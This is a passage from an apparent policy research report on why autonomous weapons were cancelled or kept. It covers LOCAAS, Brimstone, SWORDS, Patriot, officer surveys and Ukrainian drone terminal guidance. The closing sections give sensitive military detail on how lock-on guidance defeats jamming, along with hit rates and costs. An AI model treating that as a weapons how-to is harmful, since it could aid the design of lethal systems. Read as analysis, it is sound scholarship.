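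Public fear is more likely to have played a hidden part in LOCAAS than in the other cases, since leaders who worry about killing the wrong people may also worry about the headlines. But the worry Work describes grew with the area searched. That fits a fear of hitting the wrong target, because the chance of coming across a school bus rises with the area. Someone who objects to a machine deciding to kill should object just as much to a search of one square mile as to a search of 62.

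The Air Force's treatment of the CBU-105 also suggests that the size of the search area mattered. American aircraft dropped this guided canister during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles, and each munition finds a vehicle with laser and infrared sensors. The Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group, but not the individual vehicles. The canister covers roughly 15 acres, while LOCAAS was designed to search an area more than 2,000 times as large.

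### Brimstone's extra laser

Britain's Royal Air Force put the Brimstone missile into service in 2005. It was a heavily modified American Hellfire, designed to stop massed Soviet armor. The original Hellfire needs someone to keep a laser on the target until impact. Brimstone carried a radar that could tell vehicles from their surroundings, so a jet could fire several missiles at a distant column and turn away.

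Before launching Brimstone, the crew entered a target position, the points at which the missile should start and stop searching, and an instruction to destroy itself if it found nothing, according to a 2006 briefing to the Precision Strike Association. The missile then looked for vehicles inside that "kill box", according to CSIS's profile of the weapon. Under the Pentagon's definition, Brimstone would be semi-autonomous if the crew had seen a column and fired at it, but autonomous if they knew only an area where vehicles might be.

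By the time Brimstone arrived, the RAF was fighting insurgents in Iraq, and in June 2008 Britain announced that Tornado jets would go to Afghanistan early the next year. Within a week the head of the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, confirmed that Britain was fitting the missile with a second seeker under an urgent wartime purchase, which he said would make it more capable against current targets. FlightGlobal (2008) explained that the change would put a person in the loop and reduce the risk of targeting errors and collateral damage.

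Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives the more specific reason that new rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact. Brimstone's radar could not easily distinguish a school bus full of children from a pickup truck full of insurgents. Engineers added a laser seeker to the missile's nose and kept the radar, and the modified version entered service in 2008. The link to the rules of engagement comes from this article, since Torpy's remarks, as FlightGlobal reported them, did not mention the rules.

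The RAF used the original mode in 2011, during the war in Libya, after NATO found a large group of the Gaddafi government's armored vehicles in the desert near Sebha. Tornado crews fired about two dozen Brimstones in one salvo, with each missile's radar guiding it to a separate vehicle, a technique never before used in combat. Observers afterward saw seven or eight vehicles burning.

Sebha is useful evidence because the missile and the air force were the same as before, and nothing suggests that British voters had become fonder of autonomous weapons since 2008. The Sebha vehicles were military and stood together, so a missile that chose the wrong one would probably still have hit an enemy. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Britain has rarely let Brimstone use its full autonomy. But it did not remove the capability, and the *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) from MBDA, the missile's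 manufacturer, still lists a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once.

Voters dislike civilian deaths, and governments write rules of engagement partly with that in mind, as a defender of the fear explanation could point out. But voters would be just as angry if a pilot hit a civilian bus with a laser-guided weapon. Fear of civilian deaths restricts crewed aircraft as well as autonomous weapons, so it is not the same as a fear of killer robots.

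### SWORDS and the story of the rebellious robot

SWORDS is the best-known American armed robot, although it could not choose a target. The Army and a Massachusetts company, Foster-Miller, built it by mounting a light machine gun on the Talon, a small tracked robot that soldiers already used for bomb disposal. A soldier steered it from a terminal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, it fired only when the operator had identified a target on video and pressed a button. The Army sent three to Iraq in the summer of 2007.

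The legend that armed US robots tried to aim at American soldiers in Iraq dates from April 2008. Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of buying ground combat systems, told a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Popular Mechanics reported the remark and concluded that the Army had pulled the robots out. Within days, The Register joked about a machine rebellion in *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008). By then the story placed the incident in Iraq and made American soldiers the targets, but Fahey's quoted words mentioned neither.

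The maker and the Army both corrected the story. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reported that a Foster-Miller spokeswoman called it an "urban legend". She said the robot had moved without a command three times, all before it passed its safety certification. A loose wire caused one movement and a broken solder joint another. In the third, a motor burned out and the robot slid backward down a hill. Fahey himself wrote in an email that SWORDS was still deployed.

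*Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010) reproduces the Army's fuller statement, which came from Duane Gotvald, the deputy manager of its robotics project office. Gotvald said that the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not yet fired the gun in combat. He also said that some technical problems remained and that the program had no current funding. Popular Mechanics then published a long update. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*, its reporters still could not learn what the technical problems were or why the money had stopped.

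The corrections ended the story that the robots had rebelled, but not the suspicion that something had gone wrong. The most useful reporting was Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, in the trade magazine National Defense. The article quoted Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller executive, saying that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable with sending the robots on combat missions for safety reasons. Soldiers had put the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags, and Quinn asked why the Army did not simply put the gun on a tripod instead.

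Magnuson also reported that Fahey had given the Pittsburgh conference much the same explanation from the Army's side. Fahey said the turret had moved without a command and, although the gun never fired by itself, "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed the Army's haste in building the robot for an urgent wartime request without the usual thorough engineering. Years later, Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* gave a slightly different version, in which a robot's body rolled forward or back by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. A commander in Iraq then ordered soldiers to weigh the robots down. The accounts differ on which part moved, but in both, officers lost trust in the machine after it malfunctioned.

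The Army was short of money for armed robots before the story broke. It had approved 80 more, but in August 2007, eight months before the conference, *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) quoted an Army spokesman who blamed limited funding for the delay. Quinn also said the Army had no tactics for armed ground robots and could not develop them without enough robots to train with, but would not buy more until it knew how to use them.

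Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel, wrote in a paper for the Naval War College that concrete and steel blocked the radio signal, so in a city the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot. Each robot also needed its own operator, so it did not free any soldiers for other work. She opposed arming ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan for other reasons, mainly the laws of war, the needs of counterinsurgency and the ethics of the military profession. Meanwhile, the military had sent at least 6,000 unarmed ground robots to the two wars. Soldiers were willing to work with robots, including the Talon, the model SWORDS was built on.

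Fear appears in the SWORDS story once, in Fahey's warning that a serious accident could keep armed robots out of the field for 10 to 20 years. He did not say whether he expected the backlash to come from Congress, the press, the Army's own generals or someone else. He concluded that the engineers had to make the robot work properly first. The public's jokes came after soldiers had put the robots behind sandbags, so the jokes cannot explain that decision.

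### Weapons that stayed in service

Israel's Harpy can search for longer than LOCAAS could and operates without human supervision, yet it has stayed in service and been sold abroad. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, openly calls it an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS. The munition compares the radio emissions it detects with a library of enemy radars and dives on a match.

The kind of target explains much of the difference. An air defense radar broadcasts a recognizable signal whenever it operates, so the Harpy can search a large area without having to tell military trucks from civilian ones by their shape. It can still kill people standing near the radar, and it may lose its target if the crew switches the radar off.

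Israel sold the Harpy drone to several countries, including China. The sale to China led to a serious dispute in 2004 and 2005, when the United States objected to Israel upgrading the drones. American officials were worried about a rival having the weapon, not about it choosing targets without a person.

The U.S. Navy's CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, also relied on targets that were hard to confuse with anything else. It was a mine anchored in deep water that contained a torpedo. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for submarines, and when it detected a hostile one, it released the torpedo without human approval. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low because there are no civilians that deep, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

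The most widespread autonomous weapons protect ships and bases from missiles. The Phalanx gun fires 75 rounds a second. One of its radars searches for objects whose movement matches a known threat, and another tracks the gun's bullets to correct its aim. Two dozen American allies have bought it. Aegis, which controls a warship's air defenses, and Patriot, the Army's ground-based equivalent, have automatic modes for attacks too large for people to handle. Both entered service in the 1980s, and their operators can take back control.

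Naval officers have long worked with these machines. Rear Admiral David Hahn, who ran the Office of Naval Research in 2019, saw newer AI weapons as an extension of existing automation. He told the Center for Public Integrity that his view came partly from serving aboard a nuclear submarine, whose computers could stop a reactor's chain reaction faster than he could. The public has protested little against missile defenses, though it may not know that these weapons can fire on their own.

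The Navy did not turn against automation after a deadly accident either. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which used Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Work attributes the mistake to commanders overwhelmed by simultaneous threats from aircraft and gunboats, and he argues that better automation might have prevented it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its two crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because equipment on the aircraft had failed. The battery also lacked a working connection to the wider network, which might have shown where the aircraft came from.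 The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to act.

A person launched the missile, but relied on a label that software had supplied. This shows the weakness in requiring a human decision before every shot, because the crew had the authority to refuse but no information that would have given them a reason to.

On April 2 a Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the operators believed the aircraft was an Iraqi ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 had fired at a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting him. Nobody was hurt, but the incident suggests how quickly aircrews could come to see a friendly weapon as a threat.

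The Defense Science Board, which later reported that autonomy was underused, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. The system had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles. But the board found that batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen, but was dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended involving operators more and changing the software, displays and training.

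The accidents gave commanders and pilots reason to distrust the Patriot, which its operators had trusted too readily. The Army still kept the system and its automatic capability because people could not react fast enough to a large missile raid. Public anger, especially in Britain, was mostly about friendly fire and the failure to protect allied aircrews.

The shootdowns may also have affected other programs. They happened about two years before LOCAAS ended, so the officials who judged its risk of unintended attacks must have known of them, though no public record shows that they linked the two. If they did, their caution came from an accident that killed three allied airmen rather than from a film.

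### Comparing the cases

The documented reasons are about targeting, accidents and money, but the quality of the evidence varies a good deal.

| Weapon | What happened | Documented cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Withdrawn in the 1990s | Could not reliably find the intended ship; Soviet threat ended | Fair on the cause; simulation results and withdrawal date are second-hand |
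| LOCAAS | Cancelled in the 2000s | Risk of hitting the wrong target; an operator link added cost and could be jammed | Weak: one later account, partly supported by trade reports |
| Brimstone | Laser mode added in 2008; autonomous mode kept | Rules of engagement where civilians were present | Good on the change; second-hand on the rules |
| SWORDS (remotely operated) | Three kept in fixed positions; 80 more never bought | Uncommanded movement, loss of confidence, no funding | Good on the first two; the reason for the funding decision is unknown |
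| Harpy | Kept and exported | Easily recognized target; useful against air defenses | Fair: the link between target type and success is an inference |
| Phalanx and Aegis | Kept | Attacks too fast for people | Good |
| Patriot | Kept after friendly-fire deaths, with calls for more human control | Same need for speed; too much trust in software | Good: official reviews |

Only three of the weapons that could choose their own targets were dropped or restricted, and public fear of killer robots is not a documented cause in any of the three cases. If fear were the main cause in half of all such cases and always left a trace in the record, there would still be a one in eight chance of finding no trace in three cases. If it were the main cause in only a quarter, the chance would be about 42 percent. Fear is therefore unlikely to have been the usual cause, but three cases are too few to rule out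 that it sometimes was. If officials often hid the reason, the evidence is weaker still.

Cancellation is also common among military robots of all kinds. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (2016) followed up 30 systems that Peter Singer had profiled in 2009. Thirteen were active, three were still in development, and 14 were cancelled or inactive. Since nearly half were cancelled or inactive within seven years, the loss of an autonomous weapon needs no special explanation. The study also illustrates how heavily the public record focuses on American systems, since 31 of the 36 it covered came from the United States. Russia and China have presumably cancelled weapons too, but they publish fewer budget documents and their officials rarely explain such decisions at trade conferences.

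The sample excludes secret programs, and it is hard to know which way that biases the result. Including them might make fear look even less important, since people can't protest a weapon they haven't heard of. But officials might classify a program because they expect the public to hate it, in which case the sample is missing the programs where fear mattered most.

The weapons in the table that choose their own targets were designed to attack ships, vehicles, radars, aircraft and missiles, not individual people. SWORDS was the only weapon in the table built mainly to shoot at people, and a soldier made every choice for it. Pollsters mostly ask the public about machines that decide to kill, but the weapon that best fits that description, one that chooses and attacks people on its own, has no public program history. Immature software probably explains most of that gap, but restraint that left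 no record may also have contributed.

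## Interviews with officials and surveys of officers

Interviews and surveys can reveal motives that officials may have left out of the files, such as dropping an idea for fear of a public outcry. Researchers have interviewed people who bought, commanded and flew uncrewed aircraft, and surveyed the troops who relied on them. These people mostly blame slow progress on service habits, awkward equipment and buying rules. Some also mention the public, but usually because they thought Americans would not tolerate casualties, which was a reason to buy drones.

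### Beliefs about war and the public

The most thorough interview study is *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), in which the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald examine why the United States bought some kinds of uncrewed weapons in quantity and neglected others. According to a review by Rhodes for the Australian Army, their interviewees included former defense secretary William Perry, Robert Work, and Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official who later ran the Air Force. According to New Books Network's *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare*, they also studied military doctrine and historical sources and used process tracing, which means breaking a decision into steps and looking for evidence that the supposed cause was at work in each one. For example, if a belief led to a purchase, somebody must have held it, persuaded people who controlled money, and got a program into the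 budget.

Schneider and Macdonald's book goes well beyond autonomous weapons to cover anything that puts distance between a person and the violence, from naval mines and torpedoes to missiles, satellites and the Predator. They argue that neither improving technology nor bigger budgets can explain what the country bought. Improving technology does not explain why it chose remotely piloted aircraft over long-range missiles, why its mines changed so little, or why the Air Force, a service run by pilots, led the adoption of drones. Bigger budgets are not enough because someone has to decide how to spend the money.

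Schneider and Macdonald's own explanation starts with two beliefs. One is that technology occasionally transforms war and that whoever adopts it first wins. This belief's main champion was Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank. In the 1980s his office translated Soviet research on automation and argued for long-range sensors and precise weapons. Marshall also cultivated junior officers and civilians who later rose to senior posts. Schneider and Macdonald call people like him policy entrepreneurs, who promote an idea for years and push it through when a war or a political crisis gives them an opening.

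The other belief is that Americans will not support a war that kills many American troops. It spread through the armed forces after Vietnam and made uncrewed aircraft attractive. Senator John Warner made the same argument in 2000 when he called for a third of the deep-strike fleet to be uncrewed. So the public fear discussed most in the book, the fear of American casualties, pushed the Pentagon toward uncrewed weapons.

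Officials attributed this fear of casualties to the public. At the book's launch, according to the Hoover Institution, Schneider said that her military education had reinforced the belief that Americans would not accept casualties, but that research had since complicated it. Americans mind casualties most when they do not believe in a war or expect to lose it. If officials could act for decades on a simplified idea of what the public would accept, they could also have exaggerated its fear of killer robots. But they discussed casualties openly in military planning and education, where a comparable worry about killer robots should also have left some trace. The comparison is imperfect because an officer may be proud of having wanted to save soldiers but ashamed of having feared bad publicity.

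Even an idea with a champion had to suit the service that would pay for it. Schneider said the Air Force was more willing than the other services to buy uncrewed aircraft, but it did so in ways that preserved its core idea of strategic air power. War could override such preferences, but the services tended to return to familiar practices in peacetime.

Rhodes also lists acceptance within ethical ideas about warfare among the influences the book identifies. On the accompanying podcast, the book's two authors give an example of moral objections from the American Civil War, when the Confederate general Rains buried mines in the path of Union troops. Commanders on both sides disliked the practice. In 1864 the Union general William Tecumseh Sherman decided that mines were justifiable against an advancing army but malicious once that army had taken the ground. These objections came from officers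 during the war, and the Union army adopted mines anyway.

Reviewers have found weaknesses in the argument. Coventry (2026), writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, objected that the book almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the Predator. That is a serious gap, because the CIA lacks a military service's traditions and so offers an obvious test of whether those traditions slowed the services. Much of its work was also secret, so the comparison might also have helped show whether publicity mattered. Hutto, in a review for Air University, called the causal process "somewhat ambiguous" and was not fully convinced that policy entrepreneurs drove events. He thought wars drove much of the change, and that champions failed when their technology did not suit the needs of the time. Rhodes wanted more on what commanders needed. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could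 watch a place for longer than crewed aircraft could.

Hutto and Rhodes give somewhat less weight to beliefs than the book does, and more to wars and military needs. Neither suggests that the book overlooked public fear of armed robots. But the book mainly explains why the United States had Reapers and too few cheap drones or missiles, so its silence about that fear is weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

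### Troops who call in air strikes

The book grew out of an earlier project on whether soldiers trusted drones. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) report questioning about 450 people between 2014 and early 2015. Some were controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and others were observers, who help them find targets. The researchers described combat situations and asked whether respondents would prefer a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft.

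Almost 90 percent of those surveyed preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. Sixty-three percent preferred one when both aircrew and ground troops were in serious danger. Controllers said in interviews that they would take one crewed A-10, an attack jet that ground troops love, over ten remotely piloted ones. They wanted a pilot whose life was at stake, and some imagined drone crews as "coffee-drinking gamers".

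A person flew each of these drones and decided when to fire, so the troops' distrust cannot have been fear of a machine that chooses whom to kill. They distrusted a distant human operator. The gamer stereotype may owe something to popular culture, but it has little to do with killer robots like the Terminator.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They found only weak evidence for their expectation that experience builds trust. On average, respondents had used drones for 20 percent of the strikes they had directed. Those above that average were slightly more favorable to drones, but if experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 31 percent of the time. Contact with drone crews had a somewhat stronger association with favorable views, which chance would produce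 about 11 percent of the time.

Askonas and Howard (2018) were one of two groups that criticized the survey. In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, they argued that most controllers and observers probably had little or no experience of air support from drones. They thought the A-10 question invited an emotional answer, much like asking a cavalryman in 1913 to choose between one horse and ten cars. They also knew of only one case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which an American drone had hit American troops, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft, though there were many more of those.

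The second group included experienced Predator and Reaper pilots. In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) pointed out that observers are not certified to control air strikes, so their preferences are weak evidence of what controllers want. The survey also used snowball sampling, in which respondents recommend others, and friends tend to think alike. Their best argument was the combat record. In the battle for Sirte, in Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes landed so close to friendly forces that a ground commander had to explicitly accept the risk. Troops were asking for drones in the same situation in which the survey respondents had said they did not want them.

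Troops' behavior under fire is better evidence than their answers about an imaginary battle, though the pilots had a reputation to defend. The pilots' broader figures are less persuasive. Predators and Reapers carried out about 7 percent of air strikes in the region in 2015 and 9 percent in 2016, a small rise during a growing air campaign. The survey probably recorded a real distrust that weakened as the aircraft and their crews improved. In CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), Paul Scharre traced part of the problem to drone pilots' narrow "soda straw" view of the battlefield. Engineers can widen that view even if people's feelings about robots stay the same.

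### Officers and cadets on AI

More recent surveys deal with AI itself. *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (Lushenko 2025) describes a conjoint experiment that Paul Lushenko ran in October 2023 with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent reads about a hypothetical technology whose features vary at random, and comparing the average ratings shows how much each feature matters. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, officers rated their trust from 1 ("strongly distrust") to 5 ("strongly trust"), and nearly a hundred gave usable answers. They were a convenience sample and did not represent the armed forces.

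Lushenko expected to learn what earns officers' trust, since Pentagon planners often assume that troops will trust AI automatically. He reported in Brookings' *Trust but verify* that officers can be skeptical of working alongside AI, and that their trust depends on its technical specifications, its effectiveness and how people oversee it. According to a second-hand account in Higher Education Whisperer (2024), officers were most comfortable with non-lethal AI, and would trust lethal AI more if it protected their own troops. Michael Horowitz had found a similar effect in experiments with the public.

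Officers may be right to be cautious. Defense One (2026) reported on a study that compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 demographically similar members of the public. The researchers, from Georgetown, the University of Pennsylvania and the U.S. Military Academy, studied both relying too much on automated advice and rejecting it too soon. One worry they tested was that the pressure of battle would make military people more likely to accept bad advice from a computer. They think preparation for making decisions, including decisions with AI, helps people use AI appropriately, but their study could not prove this.

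A survey that measures only trust cannot show whether officers would reject sound advice from a computer, which would slow the adoption of AI, or only bad advice, as they should. An officer might also report low trust because of horror at killer robots or a bad experience with equipment such as a radio. Lushenko's results fit practical reasons better than moral ones, because officers responded to how well the technology worked and who supervised it. But campaigners also demand supervision, so moral concern may be part of the explanation.

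### Eight barriers

The broadest recent account of what slows the Pentagon is an August 2026 study by Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. Steckler drew on his own experience and on interviews with people in the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. They included two officials who had worked on Replicator; Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center; a former Shadow drone operator; and Ukrainian soldiers.

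He sorted the obstacles into eight groups and considered what a major war would do to each.

| Barrier | An example Steckler gives | What he expects in a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models do about 30 percent worse on a drone's small processor than in a laboratory | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Resistance at first, then change |
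| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one small munition | Much faster decisions |
| Political obstacles | Congress blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | The United States depends on China for batteries and rare earths | Higher output, but some shortages last for years |
| Testing requirements | The Fire Scout drone flew a year after its contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Faster tests, with a minimum standard |
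| Integration complexities | A ship's captain delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat | Months or years of training and reorganization |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but people keep authority over force |

Steckler puts public opposition in his fourth group of barriers, alongside Congress, defense companies and local jobs. He did not score the barriers, so their order is not a ranking. He wrote that groups such as Human Rights Watch were "likely to stir public opposition", and that pressure from constituents would probably matter in the months after his study. He mentioned protests by technology workers, but his examples of delay in the weapons programs themselves came from Congress's control of money and its defense of old equipment. Shanahan, for instance,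 remembered feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes" by a House subcommittee whose members wanted him to justify his budget line by line.

Steckler expects politics to give way early in a major war, which resembles the fear explanation's prediction about timing. But he expects buying procedures to give way quickly too, so a sudden rise in adoption after a war begins would not show which of the two had been slowing it.

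### Apaches and Shadows

Steckler's main example of cultural inertia began with Task Force ODIN, a successful unit that paired Apache attack helicopters with armed and unarmed drones in Iraq in 2006. The drones watched an area continuously and relayed radio messages over the horizon, which helicopters could not do for long. A.T. Ball, the colonel who commanded the brigade, said the pairing raised the success rate of missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The task force constantly changed its software, equipment and methods as it learned.

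In 2014, the Army began experimenting with pairing Apache helicopters with the RQ-7 Shadow, a surveillance drone already in service. It was retiring its old scout helicopter, the OH-58, and saw the pairing only as a stopgap. The Shadow's manufacturer, Textron, had designed it so that its crew could hand control to an Apache pilot. The drone would fly ahead, find a target and mark it, and the Apache would fire from behind cover. An officer in the first squadron to deploy with the arrangement said the aim was to give Shadow operators a "gun pilot mentality".

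The Shadow drone was badly suited to the job. It took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its controls did not fit smoothly into the Apache's cockpit, where the crew already had too much to do. Jim Lollar, who had operated Shadows, told Steckler that infantry units valued the drone for surveillance but aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. One company commander explained that better surveillance aircraft were available where the unit was fighting.

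The Army nevertheless kept the program going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler blames a culture that promoted officers who reported success and gave junior leaders no good way to report failure. The Army named his own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers that praised the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end.

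Other officers protected crewed aircraft more openly. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, dismissed the idea of buying more drones. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms," he said. His remark clearly supports the organizational explanation, and he made it before the war in Ukraine made small drones look like an obvious purchase.

Public fear had no visible part in the Army's experience with the Shadow, a surveillance drone that people controlled and no campaign opposed. The case shows that the Army could lose a decade to its own habits and an unsuitable aircraft. It is weaker evidence of how quickly the Army would have adopted a good autonomous weapon, because its mistake here was keeping a poor system for too long.

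### What the Pentagon asked its advisers

In March 2010 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked the Defense Science Board to find the "systemic barriers" to using autonomy. The request listed several possible barriers, including failures of imagination, old doctrine, an unmotivated industry and the buying process, but did not mention public opinion. The board's task force finished gathering information in October 2011, a year before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed.

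Even so, the task force titled the first section of its summary "Misperceptions about Autonomy are Limiting its Adoption". This is the best official testimony for the fear explanation because the advisers raised the subject unprompted. The campaign did not yet exist, which also suggests that some leaders' alarm came from the press, films or their own imaginations.

But most of the distrust the task force described was about reliability. Commanders and operators doubted that autonomous functions would "operate as intended in all situations". They had good reason, because no uncrewed autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before troops received it. The task force also linked poorly designed automation to friendly-fire deaths, citing research on the Patriot. It recommended better tests and training to build trust.

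No one on the board represented the public. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems had people on the task force, and six of the 24 briefings came from companies that sold to the military. Contractors benefit if the Pentagon concludes that its customers' worries are misconceptions. But the task force also listed poor design among the main obstacles, which reflected poorly on the contractors.

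Press coverage gave the board's complaint some support. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012) assured readers that the advisers were not calling for Skynet "at this time". *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* (Goldsmith, 2012) quoted the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who wrote of a "cloud of distrust and misunderstanding" over the robots the Pentagon already had.

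In November 2014 Frank Kendall, then an under secretary of defense, asked the Defense Science Board for a new study of the limits on autonomy, "both technological and social" (Tucker, 2014, *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence*). C4ISRNET's *No terminators, but autonomous systems vital to DoD future* (2016) reported that the board's 2016 response emphasized trust among soldiers, commanders and civilians. Another C4ISRNET article noted that the board also expected skepticism and resistance to autonomous weapons. A warning about future resistance is weaker evidence than an account of a program that the public had stopped.

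### How far to trust the testimony

Few insiders say public fear changed their own decisions. Robert Work's complaint about Skynet comes close, as does the warning by Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for SWORDS, that one accident could set armed robots back by a decade or more. Neither man named a program that public fear had delayed. General Paul Selva told an audience in August 2016 that the Pentagon spent a great deal of time checking whether its tools took the decision to inflict violence away from people. He called taking that decision away "a fairly bright line that we're not willing to cross". Selva presented the line as the military's own principle, though a skeptic could say a general would do so even if he was concerned about press coverage.

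The Pentagon officials who dealt with Replicator blamed the rules and committees that others had imposed on them. People usually blame somebody else for delay, and public critics would have been an easy target here. Steckler's account of his squadron is more credible than most because he describes his own unit winning an award for persisting with a failure.

Memory is another problem. The Marine whose remark started Schneider and Macdonald's project says on their podcast that "we may not like it, but unmanned is inevitable". In the book, according to Hutto, the Marine says that it does not matter which kind of aircraft is better because "Unmanned is the future". The meaning is almost the same, but the wording has changed, even though both researchers heard the remark. An official recalling why a meeting rejected a weapon in 2005 has a harder task, and has since learned which weapons mattered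 in Ukraine.

The choice of questions may matter most. The air-strike survey compared crewed with uncrewed aircraft, and Lushenko studied officers' trust in the technology. Neither was designed to find out whether an officer had abandoned an idea because of how it would look. Interviews with former leaders also favor people whose ideas went far enough to attract a historian, and someone who quietly withdrew a proposal is less likely to be interviewed. To test for fear directly, an interviewer would have to ask about particular decisions, for example who mentioned reporters or Congress when the Air Force wanted to add an operator to LOCAAS.

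## Battlefield evidence from Ukraine, Russia and China

Officials can forget why they held a weapon back, or give a flattering reason. Comparing countries partly avoids this problem because it relies on what armed forces did. If public fear had been the main thing slowing autonomous weapons, they should have spread quickly where governments had little reason to heed it. Campaigners have almost no influence over the Russian and Chinese armed forces, and Ukraine has been fighting for survival since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

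Autonomous weapons did not spread during the first three years of the war in Ukraine. Millions of drones went to the front, and a person chose the target for nearly all of them. In 2025, Russia began using a drone that apparently picks its own targets, and such drones became more common on the Russian side in 2026.

### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Most drones at the front are small first-person-view (FPV) aircraft, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, says drones now account for over 95 percent of strikes (quoted in Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

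An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link that carries video one way and commands the other. An enemy can jam the link by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units put portable jammers beside valuable equipment, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 meters, so the pilot tends to lose control in the last seconds, when aim matters most. Hills and buildings also block the link, and Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour covers 33 to 50 meters.

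Terminal guidance lets a drone fly the last stretch to its target itself. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes one widely used system, the VGI-9. The pilot enters a code to unlock the targeting software, then flies toward the enemy while the screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio. If jamming drowns out the signal, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. When the pilot spots a target and locks the software onto it, the drone dives without further input.

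A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law works in much the same way. Once the pilot flips a switch, one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as it moves. With recent software, a drone can lock on from about a kilometer away, well beyond a portable jammer's range.

The Pentagon would class these drones as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. The same goes for the quadcopters Ukraine used against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb. Their pilots picked the targets on a screen, according to Just Security, though the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal.

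### Hit rates, prices and pilots

CSIS found that AI-assisted guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from roughly 10–20 percent to roughly 70–80 percent. These figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell the modules, and not from a controlled trial. CSIS also described the improvement as three to four times, although a rise from 15 to 75 percent, the midpoints of its ranges, is fivefold. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50 percent of the time without AI guidance, so their gain is closer to double. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

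Even a smaller gain in accuracy would lower the cost per hit. If a plain drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a guidance module for $300, the price Steckler gives for The Fourth Law's product, and raising the hit rate to 75 percent would cut that to about $1,070. A year earlier, CSIS had put the cost of the company's module at only $50 to $100, perhaps for a simpler version.

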